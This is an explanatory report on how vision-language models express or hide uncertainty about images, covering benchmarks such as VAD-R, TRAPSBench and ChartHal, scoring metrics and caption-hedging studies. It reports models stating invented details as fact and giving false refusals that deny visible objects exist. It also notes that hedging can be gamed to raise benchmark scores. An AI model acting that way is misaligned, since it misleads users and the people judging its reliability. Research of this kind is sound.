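# Whether vision-language models acknowledge uncertainty when asked directly and when describing an image freely

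## What counts as acknowledging uncertainty about an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and replies in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read labels and street signs, and answer questions about what a camera recorded. The image often leaves the answer unclear because something blocks the view, the focus is poor, or the question could refer to either of two objects. The reply can then acknowledge the uncertainty or include an invented detail. Which it does depends heavily on how the request is worded, and researchers have used several different wordings, sometimes under the same name.

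An invented photograph can illustrate the definitions. It shows a shop on a street, with the shop's name on a low board beside the door. A parked car hides all but the first two letters, BA, so the name could be Bakery, Barber, Bank or a surname.

### From an image to a reply

Most current VLMs have three parts, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models run more efficiently. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers that represent its regions. A projector converts those lists into the language model's format for words. The language model then uses the converted image and the user's text to write the reply. The image and text are both represented as tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, and a visual token is a list of numbers that represents part of the image.

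The reply comes out one token at a time. If $Y$ is the reply, $y_j$ its $j$-th token, $L$ its length, $F^v$ the visual tokens and $F^t$ the tokens of the prompt, then

$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, Y_{1:j-1})$$

At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the prompt and the text it has already written. It then samples from these probabilities or picks the most likely token, appends it, and repeats (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). Training follows the same pattern, except that the training loss excludes the visual tokens, so the model learns to produce only text (*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, 2026).

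In this procedure, the user learns of the model's doubt only if the model puts it into words. Suppose the model has written "The sign reads BA" and gives the continuation KERY a probability of 0.40, RBER 0.35 and NK 0.25 (invented figures). If it picks the most likely continuation, the user sees "The sign reads BAKERY", with no indication that the alternatives were together more probable. The opening words also matter because every later token depends on them. For example, after "The sign reads", a name is the natural continuation.

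Detail can also get lost before the model starts writing. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 squares, which averaging then reduces to 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers 56 by 56 pixels, which might include a distant shop sign and some of the wall around it. The sign's lettering may survive the averaging because each token holds many numbers, but it may also be lost.

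### Where the uncertainty comes from

In the street photograph the evidence is hidden, but a photograph can fail to answer a question for other reasons. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, built VAD-R, a benchmark of questions about unedited photographs. Half of the questions cannot be answered from the photographs, and each of these 926 is labelled with one or more reasons. In 52.4 per cent the relevant thing was too small or too coarse in the image, and in 44.3 per cent it was blocked or not visible. The other reasons were cropping (11.5 per cent), illegible text (11.1), absent objects (9.5) and a need for outside knowledge (1.7). The shares are approximate because a VLM assigned the labels. A human expert who checked 100 of the test questions, answerable ones included, confirmed 93 of the annotations.

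An image can also have several readings when nothing is hidden. If the car were gone, the board might show a painted shape that could be a loaf or a cloud. Bistable images such as the duck-rabbit are the textbook case, but *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (2026) gives more ordinary ones: what a surface is made of, how large an object really is, and whether an item is genuine. A model shown the painted board should say "It looks like a loaf, though it could be a cloud" rather than "It is a loaf," even if the painter meant a loaf.

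A question can be ambiguous even when the image is clear. If a photograph shows three shops with three legible signs, "What name is on the sign?" doesn't specify which sign. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026), a dataset of ambiguous questions about photographs, bases the best reply on the number of candidates. With one prominent candidate the model should just answer, with two or three it should cover them all, and with five or more it should ask which one the user means. In a check against human judgement, annotators chose the intended strategy for 98 of 100 questions that called for a plain answer, but for only 32 of 50 in each case when the question called for a list or a clarifying question, so people apparently disagree about when a list gets too long.

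The last case is the model's own poor perception. The board is in full view and anyone could read it, yet the visual tokens do not represent the lettering well enough for the model to read it. This case overlaps with the first, because whether lettering is too small depends on the reader, but the difference will matter below.

The older way to classify uncertainty is to divide it into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherent unpredictability. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions about images this way, classing missing context as epistemic and ambiguous questions as aleatoric. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the division too coarse for vision-language models, partly because whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one can do about it. For example, the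 name on the shop sign can't be recovered from this one photograph, but it could be if the photographer took two steps to the left. The uncertainty in an ambiguous question is also supposedly irreducible, yet a single follow-up question can resolve it. *VLM-UQBench* instead classifies uncertainty by whether it comes from the image, the text or the combination, which helps suggest a remedy, such as retaking the picture, rephrasing the question or handing the matter to a person.

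Models also appear to treat the sources of uncertainty differently. One model in *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) scored 49.4 under occlusion but abstained in only 4.8 per cent of cases where the perspective was misleading. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), models abstained when evidence was absent but tried to reconcile degraded or contradictory evidence. A result about hidden objects therefore may not hold for ambiguous ones.

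### How a reply can show doubt

A hedge, such as "probably" in "The shop is probably a bakery", weakens a claim without withdrawing it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models put uncertainty into words, cites studies in which "possible" stood for anything from 17 to 89 per cent. It also notes that people hedge to be polite. A hedge counts as acknowledging uncertainty about an image when it applies to the part that is in doubt. If a grey car is in plain view but the shop behind it is hard to identify, "A grey car stands outside what may be a bakery" meets this test. "There appears to be a grey car outside the bakery" does not, because it hedges the car and states as fact that the shop is a bakery.

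A model abstains when it declines to answer because the evidence is insufficient, as in "The car covers most of the sign, so I can't tell the name." A bare "I cannot answer" is worse because it doesn't tell the user what is wrong with the picture. A list of alternatives gives more information, as in "BA could begin Bakery, Barber or Bank", provided it doesn't rule out possibilities that the image leaves open, as "It is either Bakery or Bank" does. A clarifying question such as "Which sign do you mean?" suits the street with three signs, but it is useless for the sign behind the car, because no reply would make that sign readable. A model can also state its confidence in a number or phrase. With only two letters visible, "Bakery, about 40 per cent sure" is defensible, but "Bakery, 95 per cent sure" is not. Whether such numbers match actual accuracy is a question of calibration, which has its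 own literature.

These categories are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, treats abstention as a spectrum. It includes replies that offer several perspectives without preferring one, which would cover many lists of alternatives, and it recognises partial abstention, where a model declines and then guesses anyway. Benchmarks draw the line between answering and abstaining in different places. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), a test built on simulated physics videos, counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of text-only language models, list "I am not sure" and expressions of high uncertainty among the forms of abstention. *TRAPSBench* would therefore count "I'm not sure, but it may be Bakery" as an answer,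 while *AbstentionBench* could count it as an abstention.

Leaving an object out of a description is neither a hedge nor an abstention, though it may look like caution. A description that mentions the car, the door and the pavement and leaves out the board makes no false claim, but it does not acknowledge uncertainty either. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether the model failed to register the board, gave it a low probability, or wrote a description too short to include it.

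The other, "There is no sign," is a confident denial. He and Chen print a real case very close to the invented one. The question asks for the number on a blue billboard that is too far away and out of focus to read. They ran one small model under six methods. One reply gave the number as 6, and another was "I cannot answer." Two replies denied that the image showed any such billboard, and one of these apologized that the question was therefore unanswerable. Only He and Chen's own method led to a reply that gave the real reason, distance and focus. The apology is worded as an abstention but makes a false claim, and a simple count of refusals would probably credit it. He and Chen therefore run a second check, which passes a refusal only if it names the evidence that is actually missing.

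### The forms of request

Studies often use five forms of request. The example requests and replies below are invented, and all concern the photograph with the car in front of the board.

| Form of request | Example | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open description | "Describe this image." | "A grey car stands in front of a shop and covers most of its sign. Only the letters BA are visible." | "A grey car stands outside Bailey's Bakery." |
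| Plain question | "What name is on the shop sign?" | "I can only make out BA. The car covers the rest." | "Bailey's Bakery." |
| Permission to abstain | "What name is on the shop sign? If the image does not show it, reply 'I don't know'." | "I don't know." | "Bakery." |
| Answerability question | "Does this image show enough to read the full name on the sign?" | "No." | "Yes." |
| Forced choice | "Is the shop a bakery or a bank? Reply with one word." | "The image confirms neither." | "Bakery." |

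Of these forms, only an open description lets the model leave out the sign, because the prompt doesn't specify what to mention.

A plain question asks about an image's content without mentioning the possibility of not knowing. Plain questions differ in the instructions that accompany them. He and Chen send only the image and the question. In their standard condition, Pramono and colleagues first tell the model that it is a module in a robot, that accuracy and efficiency are critical, and that it should finish with a final answer. The robot prompt puts more pressure on the model to commit to an answer.

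Some tests explicitly permit the model to abstain. Pramono and colleagues keep their robot prompt but add an instruction to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence is insufficient. *HalluPrism* (2026) uses a similar instruction with VizWiz, a collection of questions from blind and low-vision people about photographs that are often blurred or badly framed. The model must return "unanswerable" when the image is too unclear. These instructions also hint that some questions have no answer, so abstaining appropriately under them does not show that a model would abstain unprompted.

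An answerability question is about the evidence in the image, not about the sign itself. He and Chen ask, "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" and allow only yes or no. They also use a hybrid in which the model judges the evidence and then, in the same reply, either answers or explains what is missing.

Forced choice is the hardest form to interpret because none of the listed answers expresses doubt, so the model can show doubt only by disobeying the format. Answering "Bakery" is weak evidence of overconfidence when the model was told to choose one word from a list of two. The problem is clear in MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark that *Dr. No* (2026) describes, where some items lack the correct option, some have options that do not fit the question, and some have a question that does not fit the image. A prompt that adds "none of the above" to the list counts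 as permission to abstain rather than forced choice.

A study can vary the form of a question while keeping its content the same. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) asks about the presence of an object first as a yes-or-no question, then with "unknown" as a fallback, and then as a request to name whatever is in the image. Such designs allow cleaner comparisons than two separate benchmarks do, because the images are the same and so cannot account for a difference in the answers.

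### Two meanings of "asked directly"

"Asking the model directly" can mean asking about an image's content ("What name is on the sign?") or about the model's certainty ("Can you tell from this photograph what name is on the sign?"). He and Chen use "direct answering" for questions about content.

Their results show how much hangs on this. The test set has 300 questions, 150 of them unanswerable. Given plain questions, eight open models abstained on 11.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones on average, and three closed commercial models on 16.3 per cent. Given the answerability question about the same images, the two groups recognised 78.0 and 94.9 per cent. One writer could report that VLMs, asked directly, hardly ever admit that they cannot tell, another could report that they usually do, and both could cite the same paper. (The higher figures flatter the models somewhat. Under the answerability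 question the open models also failed to accept 22.8 per cent of the questions that did have an answer, and the closed models 31.6 per cent.)

The same confusion affects comparisons with free description. Suppose a model acknowledged the covered sign in a third of its descriptions. It would then seem to acknowledge uncertainty more often when describing freely than when asked directly if "direct" meant plain questions, but much less often if it meant answerability questions.

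Questions about certainty also come in two kinds, answerability questions about the image and questions about the model, such as "How sure are you of your answer?" He and Chen's answerability question mentions "a viewer", who need not be the model. When the car is in front of the board, both kinds of question should lead the model to express doubt. When the board is in full view but the model reads small lettering badly, only the second kind should, because a viewer could read the sign but the model should not be at all sure that it has read it correctly.

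## How is acknowledged uncertainty measured?

To measure whether a model acknowledges uncertainty about one detail, researchers ask it questions that can be answered from the image and questions that cannot, and record whether it abstains on each. An open description doesn't answer a specific question, so researchers count objects or hedges in it instead. The two kinds of results are not on the same scale, which is the main reason they are hard to compare.

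### Abstention recall, false abstention and J

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. False abstention is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. Recall means little alone, because a model that replies "I can't tell" to everything has a recall of 100 per cent. Youden's J, a statistic from 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, corrects for this by subtraction:

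$$J = \text{abstention recall} - \text{false abstention}$$

A model that abstains at random on 30 per cent of questions gets a J of 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. J is 1 only if the model abstains on every unanswerable question and on no answerable one. It is negative if the model abstains more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones.

Subtracting false abstention from recall narrows the gap that He and Chen found between plain questions and answerability questions. Under answerability questions, recall was 66.6 percentage points higher for the open models and 78.6 points higher for the closed ones, but false abstention was higher too, so J rose by only 43.8 and 49.0 points. The gap is still large, but more than a third of the original one arose because the models were more likely to say no whether or not the image held the answer.

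J ignores whether the answers are right. A model that got every answerable question wrong could still have a J of 1. Pramono and colleagues therefore multiply J by accuracy on the answerable questions, and call the result the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS):

$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{abstention recall} - \text{false abstention})$$

PECS does not use stated confidence, despite its name. A hypothetical model with 70 per cent accuracy, 40 per cent recall and 5 per cent false abstention scores 0.70 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.245. A model that always abstains has recall and false abstention of 1, so J, the difference between them, is 0 and so is PECS. A model that never abstains has 0 for both rates, so its PECS is also 0, even if it answers every answerable question correctly.

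A middling PECS is ambiguous. An accuracy of 49 per cent with a J of 0.50 also gives 0.245, but that model reads images much worse than the first one and is better at recognising which questions to decline. False abstention also usually lowers both accuracy and J, because a question the model wrongly declines is one it has not answered correctly. Both are good reasons to publish accuracy and J next to the score.

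TRAPSBench's overall table averages each column across its four datasets with equal weight. The average of several products is generally not the product of their averages, so the overall PECS can't be reproduced exactly from the other columns. For Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, the calculation gives 0.47 × (0.43 − 0.028) = 0.189, while the published PECS is 0.160.

The averages also mix different kinds of uncertainty. In two of the four datasets, the video is intact but the question is faulty, for example because it asks about a ball of a colour that never appears. In the other two, the video lacks the evidence needed to answer. Qwen3-VL Instruct's recall is 44.9 and 82.3 per cent on the datasets with faulty questions, but 13.5 and 11.6 per cent on those with missing evidence, which gives an overall average of 38 per cent. The two lower figures are the relevant ones for doubt about what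 a camera recorded.

### Counting doubt in descriptions

The simplest way to measure acknowledged uncertainty in an open description is to count hedges. A program searches for words such as "possibly", "may" and "appears to be", and reports the number per description or per hundred words. This method is easy to apply but crude, because it counts a hedge about something in plain view the same as a hedge about the part in doubt. Counts per description also rise with the length of the description.

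A more common approach checks the objects. CHAIR, a measure from 2018, compares the objects that a description mentions with a list of the objects that people have marked in the image:

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that the image does not contain}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

AMBER, a later benchmark, uses CHAIR and three other measures, which *Seeing without Looking* summarises. The first is the share of replies that mention at least one unsupported object. The second, coverage, is how much of the annotated content a reply mentions. The third, Cog, is how often the objects in a reply are on a preset list of things that people also tend to imagine.

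None of these metrics measures acknowledged uncertainty. Suppose the annotations for the street photograph list a car, a door, a pavement and a sign. The description "A grey car stands by a door, and a dog sits on the pavement" mentions four objects, one of them invented, so its CHAIR is 0.25. It includes three of the four annotated objects, so its coverage is 0.75. Changing "a dog" to "possibly a dog" affects neither score. The description "A grey car" has a perfect CHAIR of 0, partly because it leaves out the sign, which is the only object in doubt.

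Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, measured how much the treatment of hedges matters. They had five open models describe everyday photographs in detail and collected 25,497 mentions of objects. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each caption without the image and judged whether it asserted that the object was there. The image's annotations showed whether it was. Mentions that did not assert an object's presence were of four kinds: hedged ("possibly a remote control"), depictive ("a painting of a ship"), purpose ("a bench for people to sit on") and negated ("no cars are visible").

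Depending on the model, CHAIR counted 46 to 54 per cent of these non-asserting mentions as hallucinations, and 49 to 59 per cent of the hedged ones. THRONE, a newer measure that uses a language model to judge whether a caption implies that an object exists, handled negation much better but still counted 55 to 62 per cent of the hedged mentions as hallucinations.

Non-asserting mentions are rare in ordinary captions. They made up 1.3 per cent of object mentions for LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the five models, and 4.2 to 5.0 per cent for the other four. But the newer models also hallucinate much less. Of the objects they assert, 5.7 to 8.9 per cent are absent from the image, compared with 28.2 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. Hsu and colleagues calculate that non-asserting mentions therefore account for 28 to 37 per cent of what CHAIR counts as hallucination in the newer models, and about 2 per cent in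 LLaVA-1.5. A developer could improve a model's CHAIR score just by training it to hedge less, whereas a measure of acknowledged uncertainty should reward hedging.

Automatic hallucination detectors had the same weakness. Hsu and colleagues set twelve detectors so that each wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the objects that a caption asserted and the image contained. At that setting, the detectors flagged between 14 and 80 per cent of mentions that did not assert an object's presence. Adding examples of such mentions to the training data helped, but hedges remained the hardest kind to correct.

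The benchmark contains 3,083 hedged mentions, from 198 by InternVL3-8B to 958 by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These counts do not show how often the models normally hedge, because Hsu and colleagues deliberately oversampled non-asserting mentions. The hedges do seem to mark real doubt. CHAIR counts only objects it classifies as absent, so around half of the hedged objects were absent by its standard, whereas the newer models' flat assertions were wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples of captions.

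Two people rechecked GPT-4o's labels for 250 mentions. They matched its judgement of usage 90.9 per cent of the time on average, but agreement on the kind of mention was lowest for hedges, the kind that matters most here, at 82.6 per cent, compared with 98.9 per cent for negation. The benchmark also covers only 80 categories of object, so it excludes hedges about the wording of a sign, a material or whether a shop is a bakery.

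### When a model does the scoring

Free-text replies vary too much for a keyword search to sort them reliably, so benchmarks often use other language models to score them. Pramono and colleagues use the majority vote of three models, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL Instruct and Claude 4.6 Opus. These judges receive only text. In one task they classify whether a reply is an abstention, and in another they extract its answer, which a program compares with the simulator's record of what happened. Depending on the task and dataset, all three judges agreed on 88.3 to 99.5 per cent of items. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.84 to 0.99.

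Kappa is useful here because raw agreement can overstate how reliable the judges are. On answerable videos, the judges were unanimous about abstention 99.3 per cent of the time, yet kappa was as low as 0.855 in two datasets. Models so rarely abstain on those videos that a judge who always voted "answered" would agree with the others almost as often.

High agreement shows that the judges apply their instructions consistently, not that the instructions define abstention correctly. For instance, the panel must count "neither" as an abstention when a question offers two choices. A model that is shown a seesaw and replies "Neither side tips" may be making a confident claim about the scene, but the reply still counts as an abstention. The paper also reports 93.1 per cent agreement between judges and people, but that figure covers the classification of fabricated answers, not whether a reply abstained.

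*CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,062 questions about scientific charts, treats tone differently. GPT-4o alone marks each reply as pass or fail. If a factual question asks for data that the chart does not contain, the reply must say so. The rules are looser for open-ended questions, such as requests for a prediction. If the chart lacks the information, the model may either call the question unanswerable or speculate in openly uncertain language, but a definitive answer fails. If the question contradicts the chart, the model must also point out the contradiction. Even if the question suits the chart, no single answer is correct, so GPT-4o checks for plausible reasoning and a suitable degree of uncertainty. These looser rules apply to 243 of the questions.

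ChartHal could therefore accept the reply "I'm not sure, but the rate will probably pass 50", while the TRAPSBench panel would record it as an answer and give no credit for the hedge. ChartHal's rule is sensible for predictions, where a cautious guess is useful, but a model could gain marks by adding "perhaps" to every guess, including those it should make with confidence. The marks for suitable uncertainty on normal questions guard against this only as far as GPT-4o can tell a suitable hedge from an automatic one. It would be safer to record separately whether each reply commits to an answer and whether it hedges the part that is in doubt, then combine the two afterwards.

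### What can spoil a comparison

Even with good scoring, a model's results may differ between two forms of request for reasons unrelated to its willingness to admit doubt. The most obvious problem is omission. Suppose a researcher tests one model on 100 photographs with a covered shop sign and another 100 in which the same signs are readable. For each photograph, the researcher asks a plain question and also asks for an open description. The counts below are invented.

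| | Plain question | Open description |
|---|---|---|
| Covered sign: model expresses doubt | 20 | 16 |
| Covered sign: model names the shop outright | 80 | 24 |
| Covered sign: model leaves the sign out | 0 | 60 |
| Readable sign: model expresses doubt | 2 | 7 |
| Readable sign: model names the shop outright | 98 | 63 |
| Readable sign: model leaves the sign out | 0 | 30 |

Over all the photographs, J (with any expression of doubt in place of abstention) is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 for the plain question and 0.16 − 0.07 = 0.09 for the description, so the model seems to express doubt better when asked about the sign. But among the replies that mention the sign, J for the description is 16/40 − 7/70 = 0.30, and the ranking reverses. The first calculation gives the chance that a reader of the description learns about the doubt. The second shows how carefully the model words what it mentions, and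 it could mislead if the model tends to skip the hardest signs. A paper that reports only one calculation can support either conclusion, depending on which one it reports.

Another problem is that the answer format often changes along with the wording. In He and Chen's comparison, a judge model scores free replies to the plain questions, while the answerability questions allow only "yes" or "no". The request, the permitted replies and the scoring method therefore all differ.

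The reply format alone can substantially change a model's abstention recall. In one condition, Pramono and colleagues kept their standard prompt, which does not mention abstention, and added only a requirement to reply in JSON, a structured data format, with one field for reasoning and one for the final answer. On videos that stop before a chaotic outcome, such as the fall of a tumbling die, this raised recall from 42.7 to 67.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 16.9 to 8.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A yes-or-no format might also shift recall, in different directions for different models.

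An instruction that permits abstention can change which model looks better. Wang and colleagues tested models on the unanswerable questions from CharXiv, an older chart benchmark, with and without a sentence telling the model to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 76.0 with the sentence and 1.4 without it, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.6 and 18.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that such instructions make models too inclined to abstain. They may be right, but this test cannot show it, because it has no answerable questions on which a model could wrongly abstain. CharXiv also has only 19 distinct unanswerable questions.

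Finally, some benchmarks reveal which questions are unanswerable even to a model that doesn't weigh the evidence in the image. To check four benchmarks for this, He and Chen fed the question and any answer options, without the image, into Qwen2.5-VL-7B and took its hidden state (the numbers the model computes at one layer) for the last token of the prompt. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the question was answerable. The probe was right on 90.17 per cent of the questions in MM-UPD, 68.71 per cent in TUBench, 54.04 per cent in UNK-VQA and 48.22 per cent in the test set of their own VAD-R, where guessing would get 50 per cent. UNK-VQA reveals about as little as VAD-R, since 54 per cent of its questions are unanswerable and a probe that always predicted "unanswerable" would match the score.

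The probe's MM-UPD scores differ widely across parts of the benchmark. It scored 99.84 per cent on the part where some items lack the correct option and 98.10 per cent where the options may not fit the question, but only 50.01 per cent where the question may not fit the image. Calling all of this leakage is a little harsh, because when a question asks for a colour and the options are cities, the item requires noticing the mismatch in the text. Still, abstaining on such an item does not show how a model handles poor visual evidence.

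An image alone can also reveal that a question is unanswerable. TUBench made some questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a probe given only the images identified those cases with 99.67 per cent accuracy.

VAD-R's low score in the audit should carry somewhat less weight because it partly results from how He and Chen selected the benchmark's questions. They trained the same kind of probe on the same model and kept roughly the third of candidate questions on which it performed worst. A probe on a different model might detect cues that this one missed.

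Cues leaked by the question's wording can help a model with a plain question or an answerability question, but not with the prompt "Describe this image", which doesn't contain the question. On a leaky benchmark, models would therefore seem to recognise uncertainty better when asked directly than when describing an image, even if they saw the image equally well in both cases.

### The design of a fair comparison

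A fair comparison would start with matched pairs of images in which only one image shows a chosen detail. TRAPSBench creates such pairs in a simulator, for instance by placing a wall in front of a collision. With real images, a researcher could photograph a sign before and after a car parks in front of it, which would leave no traces of editing for a model to detect. The researcher would then run the text-only and image-only probes, preferably on a model that was not used to choose the questions.

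A researcher would give the model each image with every form of request, starting a fresh conversation each time and keeping the target detail the same. It would help to add an intermediate request, such as "Describe this image, including the name on the shop sign." If the model often expresses doubt under this request but rarely under "Describe this image", it mostly fails by leaving the sign out. If it rarely expresses doubt under either request but often does under an answerability question, omission cannot be the main explanation.

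All forms should allow free-text answers. The researcher can then change one thing at a time by repeating the answerability question in a yes-or-no format, and by including or omitting permission to abstain in otherwise identical prompts. Testing several paraphrases of each request would show whether a result depends on the exact wording.

The scoring should cover only the detail, not the whole reply. For each image, the judges would record whether the model described the detail correctly, described it wrongly, expressed doubt about it or left it out, and would separately mark replies that hedge but still commit to an answer. The judges need to see the request, since a bare "No" can't be interpreted without it, but seeing it might lead them to apply different standards to different forms of request. People should therefore check a sample from every form, with extra hedged replies, because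 GPT-4o's labels were least reliable on those replies in Hsu and colleagues' check.

The results should include accuracy, the omission rate and J for each form, with J calculated both over all images and over only those where the reply mentions the detail. Because every form uses the same images, the researcher can also count the images on which the model expressed doubt under one request but not another, which is more informative than comparing two averages. The test needs to be fairly large. With 150 unanswerable images, as in VAD-R's test set, a measured rate of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a difference of a few points between two requests could easily be chance.

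## Do models express doubt when describing an image freely?

Vision-language models seldom hedge when they describe an image, and the hedges they do write can come from the prompt or from training rather than from anything unclear in the image. Yet when a model has described an object that isn't in the image and researchers then ask about that object, the model says about half the time that it isn't there.

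The direct questions in this section are all about what the image shows, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", not about how sure the model is or whether the image contains enough evidence.

### How often descriptions contain hedges

An early count comes from *IC³* (Chan, Myers and colleagues, 2023). In this system, the captioning model BLIP wrote ten captions of the same photograph, choosing words partly at random so that the captions would differ. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was not given the photograph, then merged them into one sentence. Its prompt included a warning that the captions might be wrong, an instruction to point out anything it was not sure of, and the opening of the summary, "I'm not sure, but the image is likely of...".

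To test the effect of this encouragement, Chan and colleagues also ran the system without it. They used 200 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and counted the captions that contained a word such as "likely", "probably" or "possibly". There were 125 such captions (62.5 per cent) with the encouragement and 8 (4.0 per cent) without it.

The encouragement alone probably produced many of these hedges. When Chan and colleagues repeated the test with captions written by people, GPT-3 hedged in 52.0 per cent of summaries with the encouragement and in none without it. The people had seen the photographs, and their captions presumably differed mostly in what they chose to mention. If GPT-3 had hedged only where its sources disagreed about the facts, its hedging rates for human captions and for BLIP's error-prone ones should have differed more.

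Some of the hedges did reflect real disagreement among the sampled captions. For a photograph of a dessert, another captioning model wrote "A cake sitting on top of a red plate." The merged version of its sampled captions added that the dessert could also be an ice cream cake or a stack of pancakes. The model had given these alternatives some probability, but the single caption left them out. Merging could also hide doubt. If half the captions mentioned a dog and half a cat, GPT-3 sometimes described both animals when the photograph showed only one.

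People who compared the two versions side by side found the one with encouragement more correct in 72.3 per cent of cases and the other in 18.2 per cent. They found the version with encouragement more helpful in 52.0 per cent of cases and the other in 43.6 per cent. The larger lead on correctness may be partly because hedged captions contain weaker claims, which are harder to fault.

The 4.0 per cent figure comes from a text model that summarised other captions, so it is weak evidence about current VLMs. For newer models, the counts by Hsu and colleagues give an upper limit on how often object mentions were hedged. At most 5.0 per cent of mentions did not assert that the object was there, and only some of those were hedges.

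Those few hedges did tend to mark real doubt, but the models made most of their mistakes without hedging. Suppose a model mentions 1,000 objects and hedges 50 of them, the most that is consistent with Hsu and colleagues' figures. At the error rates they found, about 25 of the hedged objects would be absent from the image, as would 54 to 85 of the other 950. Even at this maximum rate of hedging, the model would have hedged only a quarter to a third of the absent objects.

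Training a model to hedge more does not ensure that it hedges in the right places. In *Using Vision and Language models for Uncertainty-Aware Image Captioning*, Brink (2025) took photographs with captions and confidence scores supplied by people, added hedges to the captions to match the scores, and fine-tuned BLIP-2 on the result. The model's use of hedges improved, but human raters did not consistently find that its doubt matched what they expected.

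On average, the original human captions in the training data departed further from the raters' expectations than the output of either model Brink tested, so part of the problem may be that people disagree about how much doubt a picture warrants. Hedged captions also scored lower on BLEURT, an automatic measure of how closely a caption matches a reference. A developer who tuned a captioning model to do well on BLEURT could therefore unintentionally train it not to hedge.

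### Hedging as a habit of style

Radiology is a useful test case because radiologists hedge deliberately, so their reports provide a baseline. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,473 chest X-ray reports containing 14,049 findings. Radiologists had expressed doubt about 2,066 of these findings, or 15 per cent.

Doctors also broadly agree on which hedges are stronger. Rabaey and colleagues had four language models compare sentences in pairs and ranked 42 common phrases by how certain each makes a finding sound. Six doctors then judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking on an average of 78 per cent of them. A model that swaps one hedge for another, or adds hedges everywhere, therefore changes what a doctor learns from the report.

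Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR²-MLLM*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to write such reports and counted its hedges. "Appears" occurred 2.03 times per thousand words in the human reports, 4.34 times in the model's reports after fine-tuning, and 8.11 times after reinforcement learning. For "suggestive of", the rates were 0.49, 2.17 and 4.74. The radiologists' most common hedge was "likely", at 2.69 per thousand words, while the trained models used "appears" most often.

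The rise after fine-tuning was expected because Chen and colleagues deliberately put hedges into the training data. They wanted the model to look again at part of an X-ray whenever it was in doubt, so they built about 1,900 examples of written reasoning. In many of these, a language model had rewritten sentences to include a hedge from a fixed list. The further rise during reinforcement learning is more informative. The use of "appears" nearly doubled during that stage, even though it added no new hedged examples and its rewards were for format, clinical accuracy, coherence and looking at the right part of the image.

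The comparison of these counts may partly be between two kinds of text, because the planted hedges were in passages of reasoning, which human reports do not contain. "Appears" also does not always express doubt, as in "the heart appears normal". In Chen and colleagues' count of 276,778 human reports, "appears" was a little over half as common as "likely". Rabaey and colleagues extracted only phrases that cast doubt on a specific finding, from reports in the same hospital collection, and found "likely" 239 times and "appears" at most 71 times. This suggests that perhaps half of the uses of "appears" express no doubt about a finding.

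The model's second looks give a rough check on whether it doubted the right cases. Chen and colleagues classed 35.0 per cent of 3,858 test cases as needing a second look. After fine-tuning, the model took one in 25.5 per cent of all cases and 25.6 per cent of those that needed it, so it did no better than chance. After reinforcement learning, it took one in 51.6 per cent of all cases and 64.3 per cent of those that needed it. If these figures all count whole cases, it took a second look in about 45 per cent of the cases that did not need one, which gives a J of about 0.20.

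The model hedged much more often, but its doubt became only somewhat better placed. The improvement was also small when GPT-4o scored 50 of each model's reports from 1 to 5 on how well their expressed uncertainty suited the evidence. The average rose from 2.38 after fine-tuning to 2.56 after reinforcement learning. The fourfold increase in uses of "appears" did not reflect anything close to a fourfold increase in doubt.

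### Asking a model about its own description

Since descriptions contain so few hedges, some researchers have looked for doubt by questioning the model about what it wrote. Wang and Lai (2026) did this in *CLOSE*, mainly with two open models, the older LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. They used images from COCO and the description benchmark AMBER.

Each model wrote a long description of an image. Whenever it mentioned a new kind of object, Wang and Lai asked it "Is there a X in this image?", showing it the image but not the description. Leaving out the description helped slightly, but whether a model's earlier words cause its errors is a separate question.

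Wang and Lai did not wait for a written answer. They took the scores that the model gave to the possible next tokens and computed a probability of "yes" from them. If $\ell_y$ is the score of a spelling of "yes" and $\ell_n$ the score of a spelling of "no", the probability is

$$p = \frac{\sum_{y} e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_{y} e^{\ell_y} + \sum_{n} e^{\ell_n}}$$

This formula makes the question a forced choice, so it doesn't account for how likely the model was to begin its answer with "It's hard to tell".

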